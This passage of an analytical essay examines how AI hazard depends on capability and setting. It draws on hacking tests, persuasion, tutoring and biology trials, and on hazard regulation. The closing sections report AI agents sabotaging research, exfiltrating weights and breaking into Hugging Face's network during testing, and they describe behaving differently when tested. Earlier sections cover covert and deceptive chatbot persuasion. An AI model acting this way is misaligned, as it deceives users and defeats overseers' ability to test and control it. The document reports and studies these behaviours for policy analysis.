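where p is the chance of success, m is the model, t the task, a the tools and access, b the budget and e the effort spent on elicitation. The Zero Energy comparison changed m, and the budget experiments changed b. It makes no sense to ask for the value of p without saying what the other letters stand for. But once a tester has fixed them, the model still makes a difference, and for the three OpenAI models on Zero Energy it was the difference between p near 1 and p near 0.

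The comparison with glass has a limit, because some dispositions depend on more than the object that has them. In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick gives the example of a key, which loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra would lose its power to break into Zero Energy if AISI rebuilt the network well enough, even if the model didn't change.

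A locksmith who can work out how to open unfamiliar locks keeps that skill when a customer buys a new lock, whereas a key to the old lock becomes useless. The Astra models seem closer to the locksmith. AISI says that they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The context view is therefore more convincing for the ability to attack one particular target than for a general skill at finding new ways in, though better defences would reduce the damage done by the general skill too.

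### Three sources of risk in the EU's code

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists three sources of large-scale risk separately. One list covers capabilities, such as offensive hacking, operating autonomously and automating AI research. Another covers propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and a tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. The third covers affordances and features of the setting, such as access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the balance between attack and defence.

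Zero Energy shows why it is useful to distinguish capability, affordances and propensity. AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the affordances it needed and measured its capability. The testers had told the model to attack, so the test could not show its propensity to attack a network unprompted, which can vary with the setting. A developer can reduce the risk by making the model less skilled, restricting its access or training it not to attack, but success with one does not imply success with the others.

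The Code treats computing power as an affordance, but AISI's experiments show that nobody can measure a capability without choosing how much computing power to use, so the line between capabilities and affordances is less neat in practice. Under the Code's testing rules, which handle this sensibly, developers are meant to adjust the budget, scaffold and tools so that they don't underestimate the model, and to match at least what realistic attackers could manage.

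A developer who follows these rules has to make some assumptions about context, because what equipment likely attackers have is a fact about the world, not the model. But the developer can make these assumptions before anyone has chosen a particular use, so the need for them supports only the weaker version of the epistemic claim.

### Can developers remove only the dangerous part?

If developers could remove a model's dangerous abilities and leave the rest, they could release a model that was useful and safe in every setting. This is harder the more closely the dangerous abilities are tied to general ones, and Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK suggests that in some fields they are tied very closely.

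HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers and had entered it in a US government competition for new standards. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In work published by Anthropic in July 2026, Mythos Preview and an Anthropic researcher found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

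The security of HAWK depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a grid could exploit it, but they had not determined whether HAWK's grid had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

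Several agents running Mythos Preview worked on the problem together, with mathematical software and access to published research. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another got it to work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management.

Little of this work was specific to attacks. The agents read papers, did mathematics, ran experiments and checked their results, and Anthropic says the capabilities behind recent AI results in mathematics also apply to cryptography. Defenders need the same capabilities to find flaws and warn people about them. The competition exists so that experts can find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it.

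Anthropic gives a similar account of how Mythos Preview became good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for this and attributes the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in the blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The post adds that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

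Some reports made a stronger claim than Anthropic did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, for example, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. A model that learns to program from large amounts of code will be exposed to many security flaws and their fixes, whether or not anyone intends it to learn hacking. To find out how much this material contributes to hacking ability, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

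EleutherAI and its collaborators ran an experiment of that kind for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data for some of them. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

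*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* notes that training a model to refuse mostly suppresses a capability rather than removing it, and a determined attacker can often bring it back. Methods that try to make a finished model unlearn something may also leave traces from which it can recover the knowledge. A suppressed capability is still in the model, so a low score after such training may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out.

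*Deep Ignorance* also documents a weakness of filtering. The filtered models could still read and apply the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering alone would therefore do little to stop an attack like the one on HAWK, where the agents could look up published research as they worked.

Knowledge is probably easier to remove from a model than reasoning skill. Details about a dangerous virus appear in a limited number of documents, and most other tasks don't require them. A developer can try to filter those documents out of the training data, but the filter has to catch nearly all of them, and if it misses too many, the developer may have to train the model again. Reasoning can't be filtered out this way, because a model can learn a little of it from almost every proof, program and argument in its training data. Removing all of those would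 also ruin the model for legitimate work.

Better reasoning may also make filtering training data less effective. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* warns that models can work out harmful information from harmless data, and a frontier model should be better at this than the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer could instead train a model only on data that teaches a narrow set of chosen skills. That might keep dangerous abilities out more reliably, but the model would not be general-purpose.

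## How much does the setting change the harm that a capability does?

Developers cannot yet remove every dangerous ability from a general-purpose model, so the harm those abilities do depends partly on where and how people use them. The ideal experiment would put one model in several settings and compare the number of injuries in each. Ethics committees would not allow that, so researchers measure milder outcomes, such as changed opinions, exam marks and completed laboratory tasks.

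### Covert and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups then each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

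Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, which would take the same person to about the 64th percentile. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, and many people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. It also had to argue gently enough to escape notice. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of these disadvantages. Velez and colleagues conclude from it that most persuasion studies probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to a conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot, and chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation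 outside a study.

A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of concealment. Chatbots promoted sponsored products, and about 61% of participants chose one when there was no restriction on how the chatbot argued. That figure fell to 41% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, and to 56% when participants were warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label.

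Warnings may work better in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy questions. The researchers had picked questions on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the result may not apply to other questions.

### Better persuaders in the same setting

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) kept the setting the same and changed the persuader. In four experiments, 6,923 people exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

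The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

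Part of the models' advantage over human debaters came from writing almost instantly and at length. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly 51 words per message and a human writing speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The slower models were still as good as some of the best human debaters, so they kept most of their persuasive power.

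The effects also faded. About ten months after most of the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

Persuasiveness also varies between models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots roughly as persuasive as campaign videos. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

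The operator's instructions also affect how much harm a model does. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as they could lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much less able to spread false beliefs. That instruction is useful to a company that runs an honest chatbot, but a propagandist would leave it out.

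### Getting people to listen

Political scientists distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Experiments on persuasion mostly measure acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than getting them to accept a message.

If 2% of voters talk to a chatbot about a policy and it changes the minds of 10% of them, it changes 0.2% of votes. A model twice as persuasive would change 0.4%, whereas reaching ten times as many voters with the original model would change 2%. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about real media, where the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

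Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. This fits the weak result for covert persuasion, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring for persuasion than it would be for hacking, because a covert campaign would try to leave no trace and a shift of a point or two in opinion is hard to distinguish from the effect of other causes. Exposure may also grow, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that US campaigns are experimenting with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters.

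### Three tutoring trials with different results

AI tutoring shows how the same general ability, explaining a subject and answering questions about it, can help in one setting and do damage in another. Nobody builds an AI tutor to do harm, so this evidence doesn't cover what an attacker would achieve. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave very different results.

| Place | Students | AI tutor | Result |
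|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Google's Gemini, in half of weekly maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Pupils in 18 middle schools | An AI tutor within Khan Academy, which pupils seldom used | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects | An assistant added to existing courses | −0.37 standard deviations |

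The figures for Sierra Leone come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials. Google's own team ran the Sierra Leone trial, and the pupils took the final test without AI. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Oreopoulos and Low reported the Tennessee results in *One Click Away* (2026).

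In Maryland, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The loss of 0.37, which comes from comparing sections of the same course, would take an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) estimated a loss of 0.29, which was statistically weaker. Students also became much less active on the university's online learning system, so the assistant may have replaced work that used to help them learn.

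These trials suggest that setting matters, but they don't isolate its effect, because the tools, the students' ages, the subjects and the measures of success also differed. The Maryland trial used final grades, which depend partly on how each instructor marks, and only 30 instructors took part.

Another university trial had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and students mostly took supervised pen-and-paper exams. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59, so AI tutoring does not always harm university students' learning.

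### The same tutor, used differently

Other experiments changed only how students used the AI. In a study of roughly 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave one group unrestricted access to GPT-4 for maths practice. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Another group used the same model, which was instructed to offer hints prepared by teachers and withhold full answers. That group did even better in practice, and the loss in the exam largely disappeared.

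GPT-4 was equally capable in both groups. Students with unrestricted access could get answers without working them out, while the others still had to do some of the thinking. A few paragraphs of instructions removed most or all of the harm to students.

Chung and colleagues changed even less in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where all the students had the same AI tutor for a programming course. Some got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, and others got them in an order chosen to suit each student. The personalised order raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. The students were volunteers in Taiwan, and The Hechinger Report noted that many were highly motivated, so less motivated students might benefit less.

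Structuring how people use AI doesn't always help. The review that describes the Sierra Leone trial also covers a trial in which guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use by only 0.09, and another in which neither made a clear difference. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomised more than 6,000 pupils to practise with or without AI, and with or without a rule that they master each step before moving on. A week later, the results were most encouraging for pupils who had both AI and the mastery rule, but the evidence was only marginally significant.

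The tutor's skill still limits what good design can achieve. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains (within a quarter of a standard deviation) on material for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. An AI tutor that regularly got the maths wrong could hardly match a human, however well teachers organised the lessons. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) found 52 studies of AI in schools strong enough to support causal conclusions, but calls the evidence sparse and warns against generalising from it.

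### Biology on a screen and at the bench

For biological weapons, the most important change of setting is from the computer to the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a terrorist's hardest work comes after reading the instructions. Two randomised studies published in 2026 let readers compare how much models help novices before and after that point.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done on a computer. Novices tackled eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that novices did not always know how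 to use them well.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less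 likely, to 2.62.

Lack of skill or supplies can limit how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. The novice has to measure tiny volumes accurately and notice when something has gone wrong, which people mostly learn through practice. The novice also needs equipment and materials, and some suppliers check their customers and orders. The researchers in the trial provided the laboratory, so the trial did not measure how many people would have failed to obtain one.

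These steps reduce the chance of harm, but a better model may still raise that chance by the same proportion. If a project has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that raises each stage's chance to 60% raises the project's chance to about 8% (0.6⁵), which is two and a half times as high. If only one person in ten can get the materials, both figures fall by 90%, but the model still multiplies the risk by two and a half.

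Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025. Laboratory trials take so long that developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time results appear. Anthropic's warning about Fable 5's skill in biology concerns a much newer model. A lack of practical skill and materials may still hold novices back about as much as in 2025, or newer models may be better at guiding them through each step. Only a new laboratory trial could show which is true.

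### The PHP flaws

An attacker who breaks into computers needs no laboratory or willing audience, so there are fewer obstacles between the model's output and the harm. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers who used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP found two critical flaws in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Its maintainers released fixes on 21 October.

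News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

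The models had found flaws that attackers could have used against much of the web. Because the people using the models wanted to repair PHP, the main early result was a patch and some disruption. Criminals who found the same flaws first could have quietly used them against sites that had no fix to install. This strongly supports the view that who uses a capability, and in what circumstances, can decide whether it helps or harms.

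But one episode can't show how much the defenders' head start achieved. There was no comparison group, five days is a short time, and victims don't always notice or report a break-in. The successful attacks on decoys also show that some attackers knew how to exploit the flaws.

Better models can also shorten the head start that a patch gives defenders. A patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, so attackers can study it and attack sites that have not installed it. Suppose that each day 20% of the remaining vulnerable sites install the patch. An attacker who needs ten days to prepare will find about 11% of the sites still vulnerable. An attacker whose model does the work in one day will find 80%, more than seven times as many. In this example, the attacker's greater capability increases the number of exposed sites, although the patch and the sites are the same.

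### Measuring what a model adds

A model can be involved in a harm that would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download, compared with closed models and older tools such as web search.

Under the framework, an assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how. The assessor then asks how large the risk already is without the model and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that the model increases the risk and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the assessor states what remains uncertain and what the analysis assumes.

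AI that finds flaws in software could help criminals discover a flaw before anyone repairs it. In 2024, criminals could already do this without AI by using fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until it crashes. Defenders also had fuzzers, offered rewards for reporting flaws, and repaired them through routine updates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that downloadable models added little risk, and that defenders could use AI as well. For fake intimate images, however, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

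Their verdict on software flaws was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. Models have since found critical flaws in PHP, and downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones on some hacking tasks. Following the same steps today would lead to a different answer about what models add. The remark about defenders has held up better, since defenders using AI reported the PHP flaws.

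The framework also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose ten new models each increase a risk by 30% over the model before. Each developer could truthfully say that its model adds only modestly to what is already available, yet after the tenth model the risk would be almost 14 times its starting level (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). An assessor can avoid this problem by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

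### When capability matters more

In persuasion, setting seems to matter more than capability. One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, whereas the AI's immediate effect on opinion was about one and a half times that of the elite debaters. In tutoring, changing the model's instructions removed most of the damage it did. Hacking looks different, because the success rate went from zero to 100% when AISI changed only the model and kept its simulated network the same.

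These ratios can't be compared directly, because they come from different experiments and depend on which settings and models the researchers chose. A plausible explanation for all of them is that the tasks differ in how much the model can do alone. A persuader needs someone to listen, a tutor needs a student to do some work, and a biologist needs materials and practical skill. A better model may do little to provide these. A model with the right tools can do almost all of an attack on a computer network itself, so its skill matters much more there.

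Experiments on typical users can also underestimate the harm from malicious ones, who choose their setting and will look for one without the usual obstacles. Velez and colleagues measured what happens when a chatbot waits for ordinary people to mention a policy. A fraudster, by contrast, can contact thousands of people, drop those who don't reply and concentrate on the few who do. Someone planning a biological attack could recruit a trained biologist instead of relying on novices.

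The setting explains much of the difference in harm when a step outside the model's control limits what the model can do. Greater capability matters more than setting when the model's lack of skill was the main obstacle, or when a new model can do the step that used to hold attackers back. Anyone who relies on the setting for protection needs to know which step limits the harm, and to check whether each stronger model can do it.

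## Can a capability be a hazard before anyone uses it?

A model that can find security flaws is a hazard under Guide 51's definition as soon as it exists, but so is a kitchen knife. Governments treat such hazards differently. People can keep knives at home, and are generally punished only if they threaten or hurt someone with one. Possessing a few other things, such as smallpox virus, is a serious crime in itself. If the most capable AI models are more like the virus than the knife, lawmakers have a reason to act before anyone uses them.

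### Hammers, uranium and smallpox

Perault's comparison with hammers matches the law in England and Wales, where an ordinary object counts as an offensive weapon only if the person carrying it intends to injure someone. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Offensive Weapons, Knife Crime Practical Guidance* gives the example of a lawfully carried penknife that was not an offensive weapon until the person carrying it used it to injure someone. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Possession of an offensive weapon in a public place*, a law firm's guide, treats a work hammer the same way. But knuckledusters and flick knives have no innocent purpose, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the person carrying one meant to hurt anybody.

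Possessing some materials can be illegal even if the owner never uses them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from possessing restricted explosives precursors, which are chemicals that can be used to make homemade bombs. According to the European Parliament's summary, countries may issue licences to people with a legitimate interest. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 70.3 License requirements*, people need a licence to own or possess special nuclear material, a category that includes enriched uranium, as well as to use it.

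*Title 18* of the U.S. Code sets stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. Possessing a biological agent is generally a crime if its type or quantity isn't reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. A researcher who knowingly keeps an agent on an official list without registering can go to prison for up to five years, even if the purpose is peaceful. Anyone who knowingly possesses or makes smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years.

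Possession does no harm by itself. A sealed vial of smallpox in a working freezer infects nobody. The best reason to restrict possession is that punishing misuse afterwards would achieve too little. A court can jail a man who attacks someone with a hammer and order him to compensate the victim, but a person who started a smallpox epidemic could never compensate everyone it harmed. The threat of prison may also not deter someone who is willing to start one.

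### How a frontier model compares

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) grades a hazard by how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Under the EU guidelines it cites, severity depends partly on whether victims can recover. Two other differences between hammers and smallpox seem relevant: what else a person needs to do harm with each, and how many good uses each has. This table gives a rough comparison.

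| Hazard | Harm one holder could do | What else the holder needs | Beneficial uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | A few injuries or deaths | Nothing | Very many |
| Explosives precursors | Many deaths | Some skill and other parts | Many |
| Enriched uranium | A destroyed city, if enriched far enough | A bomb design and rare engineering skill | Few, but important |
| Smallpox virus | A global epidemic | Very little | Almost none outside a few laboratories |
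| Frontier model | Uncertain, and greater for stronger models | Computers and tools, plus materials for a physical attack | Very many |

Uranium requires a licence and a hammer doesn't, even though a hammer can do harm as it is and uranium needs a great deal of engineering to become a bomb. The size of the worst outcome explains more of this difference than the need for further equipment does. The kind of rule also depends on beneficial uses. Smallpox virus has very few, so US law almost completely bans it, whereas most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, so their operators can get licences.

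How much harm an AI could do depends on the model. A small chatbot that writes birthday poems could do little damage. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's simulated network, and Anthropic has warned about Fable 5's skill in biology. Both are reasons to take the possibility of large disasters seriously, although neither shows that one person with a model could cause an epidemic.

The harm could also be hard to undo, because anyone who has a file can easily copy it. If police recover ten kilograms of stolen uranium, the danger from it ends. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are more like a virus, because police could never be sure of finding every copy. But as long as no copy has left the company, the developer can remove the hazard completely by deleting the file, which is impossible with a chemical that has already spread through rivers.

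A model needs less preparation than uranium before it can do harm, but more than a virus. A virus could infect a laboratory worker by accident if a vial broke, but model weights on a disk do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers. After that, an attack may cost very little, as the one against AISI's network did.

Frontier models differ most from uranium and smallpox in their benefits. Developers can't yet separate a model's dangerous skills from its useful ones, so a ban like the one on smallpox would sacrifice many of those benefits. The EU's rules on explosives precursors are a closer comparison. These chemicals have ordinary uses, and the rules restrict access to some mixtures only above a set concentration. A similar threshold for AI would require a reliable measure of capability, but a model's score depends on the tools and budget that testers give it.

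### Bisphenol A, ethanol and the cost of acting early

Chemicals regulators have long disagreed about whether evidence of a hazard is enough to justify action. Some would restrict a substance because of its intrinsic properties, while others first want to know how much of it reaches people in each use. *Risk versus Hazard* (2011) drew on 45 interviews with regulators, policymakers and industry representatives across eight EU countries, and found no clear consensus. Britain generally put more weight on risk than Sweden did.

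*Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), by the campaign group ChemSec, argues that the EU should restrict the most harmful substances in widely used products on the basis of hazard, without first calculating exposure for each use. Its example is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, formerly including those in baby bottles. The EU's food safety authority set a tolerable daily intake in 2006, cut it tenfold in 2015 and cut it by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023. People had continued to absorb the chemical while the studies accumulated, and the authority's experts concluded in 2023 that current exposure put consumers of all ages at risk.

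ChemSec adds that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. This claim is difficult to check, because people injured by a chemical are easier to count than people who would have benefited from a product that was never sold.

Ethanol shows why acting on hazard alone could be a mistake. Hospitals use it to disinfect hands, and they might have lost it if officials had acted only on the hazard from drinking it. Most of the evidence that ethanol causes cancer or harms reproduction comes from people who drank it. In February 2026, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency concluded that ethanol was safe in hand gels and general disinfectants, according to Bioenergy International's *ECHA's Biocides Committee supports approval of ethanol in disinfectants*. The committee did not decide whether ethanol is a carcinogen, because it lacked data on exposure through the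 skin and did not think studies of drinkers were a suitable basis for the decision.

Regulators can also make mistakes in identifying a hazard. In 2019, the European Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints and toys, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled in certain powder forms. Companies had the classification annulled, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment in *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025) because the Commission's scientific advisers had not considered every relevant factor when they assessed a study. The ruling does not show that the powder is safe. But even this classification, which was based on intrinsic hazard, had to specify some context, since it covered only the inhalation of powders with enough very small particles.

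ChemSec's strongest argument is that nobody can reliably estimate exposure to a substance with widespread uses. The same is true of a general-purpose model after release. But the ethanol decision shows the risk of treating all uses alike. Anthropic came close to doing this when its first biology filter on Fable 5 sent ordinary questions about lab results to a weaker model.

ChemSec's argument is much weaker before a model is released. The group accepts that assessing specific risks might work in a sealed environment where assessors know every route of exposure. An unreleased model is on computers that one company controls, so exposure should be easier to assess and limit than after release. The danger at this stage depends on how well the company contains the model.

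### Six weeks inside Anthropic

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gave reasons to doubt that an unreleased model would stay contained. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was criticising safety policies that concentrate on tests just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the consumer. But METR argued that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally, so a test just before release may come too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had similarly argued that AI could become dangerous during development, whereas a faulty brake line hardly matters to the public until the car is on a public road.

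Mythos Preview shows how long a model can be in use before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, because its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws could help attackers, but staff had already had access to it for six weeks before the announcement.

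METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure its weights, and test it for dangerous capabilities before many employees start using it.

### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model can run it without the developer's controls and train it to stop refusing requests. A careless employee might also leak the weights. METR argues that even storing a powerful model could create an unacceptable risk of theft. A developer can end the danger from its staff's use of a model by stopping that use, but stopping a training run doesn't end the danger of theft, because the weights already exist.

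Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each month of stealing a model's weights from its developer. Over a year, the chance of theft is about 11%, whether or not the developer releases the model. A safety test in the twelfth month would come too late to address the risk during the first eleven.

Delaney and colleagues mostly exclude outside thieves from their analysis. They think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. If they are right, theft is a danger for released and unreleased models alike, from the moment training produces something valuable until the developer deletes the weights or better models make them worthless.

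Theft is consistent with the causal claim, since a stolen model does harm only when the thief runs it. But it weakens the comparison to hammers, because a more capable model is a more attractive target, while few people would steal a hammer because it was better. Rules on use would also do little against a thief in a country that won't enforce them, but regulators in the developer's country can at least require it to guard the weights.

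### Use by the developer's own staff

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Writing for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, they warn that internal systems may have weaker safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers. Companies may also use them for more sensitive work, especially research on the next generation of AI.

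Some employees of AI developers use "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the safety filters on the public versions. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used one of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Developers need these versions for such tests, but an employee with a grudge, or one working for a foreign government, could get more help from them than any customer could from the public model.

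Stix and colleagues concentrate on two larger dangers. Models that do AI research could help build better models, which would then do the research faster, until people could no longer follow or control the process. Or a company could, without outsiders noticing, gain enough power from its internal models to threaten democratic government. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies use models internally.

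The scenarios start from a real practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and research. Many more steps would have to follow before this threatened democracy, and several depend on things other than the model, such as who controls the company and whether the government is paying attention.

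Apollo Research found that rules in chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation govern how companies handle dangerous products before they reach the market, and even if they never do. But most AI obligations begin when a developer releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

### A model's own actions

A model might also do harm that no thief or employee intended. METR warned that an AI agent in internal use could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to support it. Some of this could happen during training. Harm during development has already occurred. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's network, and another OpenAI incident followed in September.

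Tests don't always reveal such behaviour. Korzekwa cites an experiment in which Charles Ofria simulated evolving creatures and tried to remove mutations that made them reproduce faster. Whenever a creature mutated, the system measured it in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates in the main simulation eventually rose anyway, because the creatures had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. They were too simple to intend deception, but selection had favoured those that behaved differently during the test.

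Delaney and colleagues analyse this danger in terms of means, motive and opportunity, and harm requires all three. Capability provides the means, propensity corresponds to motive, and affordances such as internet access correspond to opportunity. A very capable model would therefore be safe in this respect if it had no tendency to exceed its instructions or no way to affect the outside world.

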